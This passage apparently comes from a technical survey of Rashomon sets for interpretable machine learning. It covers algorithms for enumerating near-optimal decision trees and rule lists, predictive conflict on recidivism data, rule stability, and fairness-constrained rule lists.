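Most later work is about sparse trees. TreeFARMS (Xin and colleagues, 2022) lists every near-optimal tree, but in no particular order. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that generates the trees from best to worst, so an interrupted run still returns the best ones. For each split, the algorithm keeps sorted lists of the left and right subtrees. The best tree with that split joins the best subtree from each list, and the next best replaces one of them with its runner-up, whichever swap gives the better tree.

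*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* presents a faster search that may miss some near-optimal trees. PRAXIS completes both sides of a candidate split with a fast, nearly greedy method and discards the split if the resulting tree is outside the margin. An exact search would discard a split only if a lower bound on the score of its completions was outside the margin. PRAXIS uses the score of one actual tree instead, so it can discard a split that has better completions within the margin. Every tree it returns is near-optimal, and on 22 data sets where the full set was known, it found at least 98% of the trees on average.

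The following times are for trees of depth five or less, with λ = 0.02 and a margin of 3% of the minimum. RESPLIT is an approximate method by Babbar and colleagues.

| Data set | Yes/no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 12 s | 0.09 s |
| Bank | 97 | did not finish | 30 min | 2.7 min | 2.4 s |
| Churn | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 43 min | 35 s |

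A modified version of PRAXIS provably finds every near-optimal rule list with one condition per rule, up to the depth limit. *Falling Trees* lets the user move between lists and trees by adding a penalty to the objective for each split that leads to further splits on both sides. A tree with no such split is a rule list.

All these programs take a fixed set of yes/no features, so how numeric features are binned affects which near-optimal models they can find. In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) list near-optimal trees exactly while allowing every threshold of a numeric feature. They found that coarse binning can miss many good trees, important features and conflicts between predictions.

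### Different predictions for the same person

In 2020, Marx and colleagues proposed two measures of conflict. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one near-optimal model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose prediction changes when a single near-optimal model replaces the optimal one. For rule lists within one point of the optimal error, Mata and colleagues found an ambiguity of 29% and a discrepancy of 11%, or about 1,900 and 700 of the 6,489 people in the training data.

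Two models can conflict more often when outcomes are noisy. If two yes/no models give a person different predictions, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people who get conflicting predictions can't exceed the sum of the models' error rates. That limit is about 71% for lists with error rates of 34.8% and 35.8%, but only 4% for two models with error rates of 2%.

Mata and colleagues also compare two lists with accuracies of 62.5% and 60.9%. One predicts yes for people with a juvenile felony and a current felony charge, and for people with more than 3 priors and no juvenile misdemeanours. The other predicts yes for men with a juvenile offence and for people aged 18–20 without priors. The two lists make different predictions for 32.5% of people.

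Lists that are each provably optimal for slightly different data can also disagree. Of the ten recidivism lists that CORELS learned at λ = 0.01, five predict yes for a 30-year-old man with one prior and a juvenile offence, and five predict no. The prediction for him depends on which tenth of the data was left out of training. A court that knew this could treat the prediction as inconclusive.

Near-optimal models also differ in which features they use, so the rules in one optimal list are weak evidence about which features matter. Arslan and colleagues measured a feature's importance by removing it and checking how much worse the best trees became. They compared the five most important features in the single best tree with the five most important across the best 10,000 trees. The overlap (features in both sets divided by features in either) was at least 0.8 on 19 of 29 data sets, and on 26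 when they used the best 100 trees instead of one. The full ranking of features was less reliable, agreeing well with the ranking from 10,000 trees on five data sets when they used one tree and on 17 when they used 100.

### How stable the optimal list is

*MOSS* (Liu and Mazumder, 2025) measures stability by comparing the rules that a method learns from different samples. The score for two models is twice the number of rules they share, divided by their combined number of rules. The average over all pairs is 1 if every model has the same rules and 0 if no two share any. The table applies this measure to the optimal lists from the ten overlapping training sets for recidivism and for the smaller set of police stops, ignoring order and treating equivalent rules as the same.

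| Data | λ | Rules per list | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 0.02 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Recidivism | 0.01 | 2–3 | 0.67 |
| Recidivism | 0.005 | 3–4 | 0.93 |
| Police stops | 0.04 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Police stops | 0.01 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Police stops | 0.0025 | 6–10 | 0.81 |

The lists are identical at the largest λ and usually less stable at smaller values. But even at λ = 0.0025, five conditions appear in all ten police-stop lists. The recidivism lists are least stable at the middle value, where the rule for men with a juvenile offence and the rule for men aged 18–20 are almost equally good. The training sets overlap heavily, so lists learned from separate samples would probably differ more.

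Sampling error limits how precisely we can rank lists. If two lists give different predictions for 11% of 6,489 people, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. When the measured difference is smaller than that, which list scores better is largely chance, so about 0.4 percentage points is a reasonable minimum for the margin θ.

MOSS optimises stability directly. It fits trees to many resampled versions of the data and records how often each rule appears. It then picks at most k rules that fit the data as well as possible, subject to a minimum on the sum of their frequencies. Raising this minimum gives more stable rules at some cost in fit. In Liu and Mazumder's example, three methods each learned nine rules from five different training samples:

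| Method | Rules found in all five samples | Share of variance explained on new data |
|---|---|---|
| SIRUS, which picks the most frequent rules | 2 | 0.74 |
| RuleFit, which considers only accuracy | 0 | 0.85 |
| MOSS | 4 | 0.83 |

These models add up weighted rules, so the numbers may not carry over to ordered lists. CORELS could do something similar by giving a smaller penalty to antecedents that recur across samples. Its bounds would need only the same small changes as when longer rules have larger penalties.

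### Choosing a list for fairness

A large near-optimal set also gives users a choice. They can pick the list that is easiest to read, avoids a feature that is hard to collect, or has the smallest gap between two groups. The alternative is to build the requirement into the search. Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, did this with FairCORELS, which minimises R subject to a limit on one of six gaps between groups:

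- *Statistical parity:* the share of people predicted yes.
- *Predictive equality:* the false-positive rate.
- *Equal opportunity:* the true-positive rate.
- *Equalized odds:* the sum of the gaps in those two rates.
- *Predictive parity:* the share of yes predictions that are correct.
- *Conditional use accuracy equality:* the sum of the gaps in the shares of correct yes predictions and correct no predictions.

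The lower bound is the same as in CORELS. An unfair prefix stays in the queue because later rules may make the list fair, but the integer-programming test that Aïvodji and colleagues added in 2022 removes some of these prefixes. Running the program with progressively stricter fairness limits shows how the best score changes.

In their tests on two data sets, FairCORELS gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier interpretable methods, and about as good a trade-off as black-box methods. On the Broward data, reducing the gap between racial groups in the share predicted yes seems to require some loss of accuracy. Among the lists that Mata and colleagues found, the smallest gap was 0.10 within one percentage point of the optimal error and 0.02 within seven points. Predicting no for everyone removes the gap but raises the error ten points above the optimum. These figures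 are for lists with at most two rules, so longer lists might achieve the same gap with less added error.

If no list in a complete near-optimal set meets the fairness limit, every list that does meet it must be worse than the optimum R* by more than θ. An approximate set can't prove this, because it might have missed a fair list that scores within θ of R*.

People can also misuse the choice among these lists. Mata and colleagues point to *fairwashing*, in which someone justifies an unfair black box with an interpretable model that looks fair. This is easier when there are more near-optimal lists to choose from.
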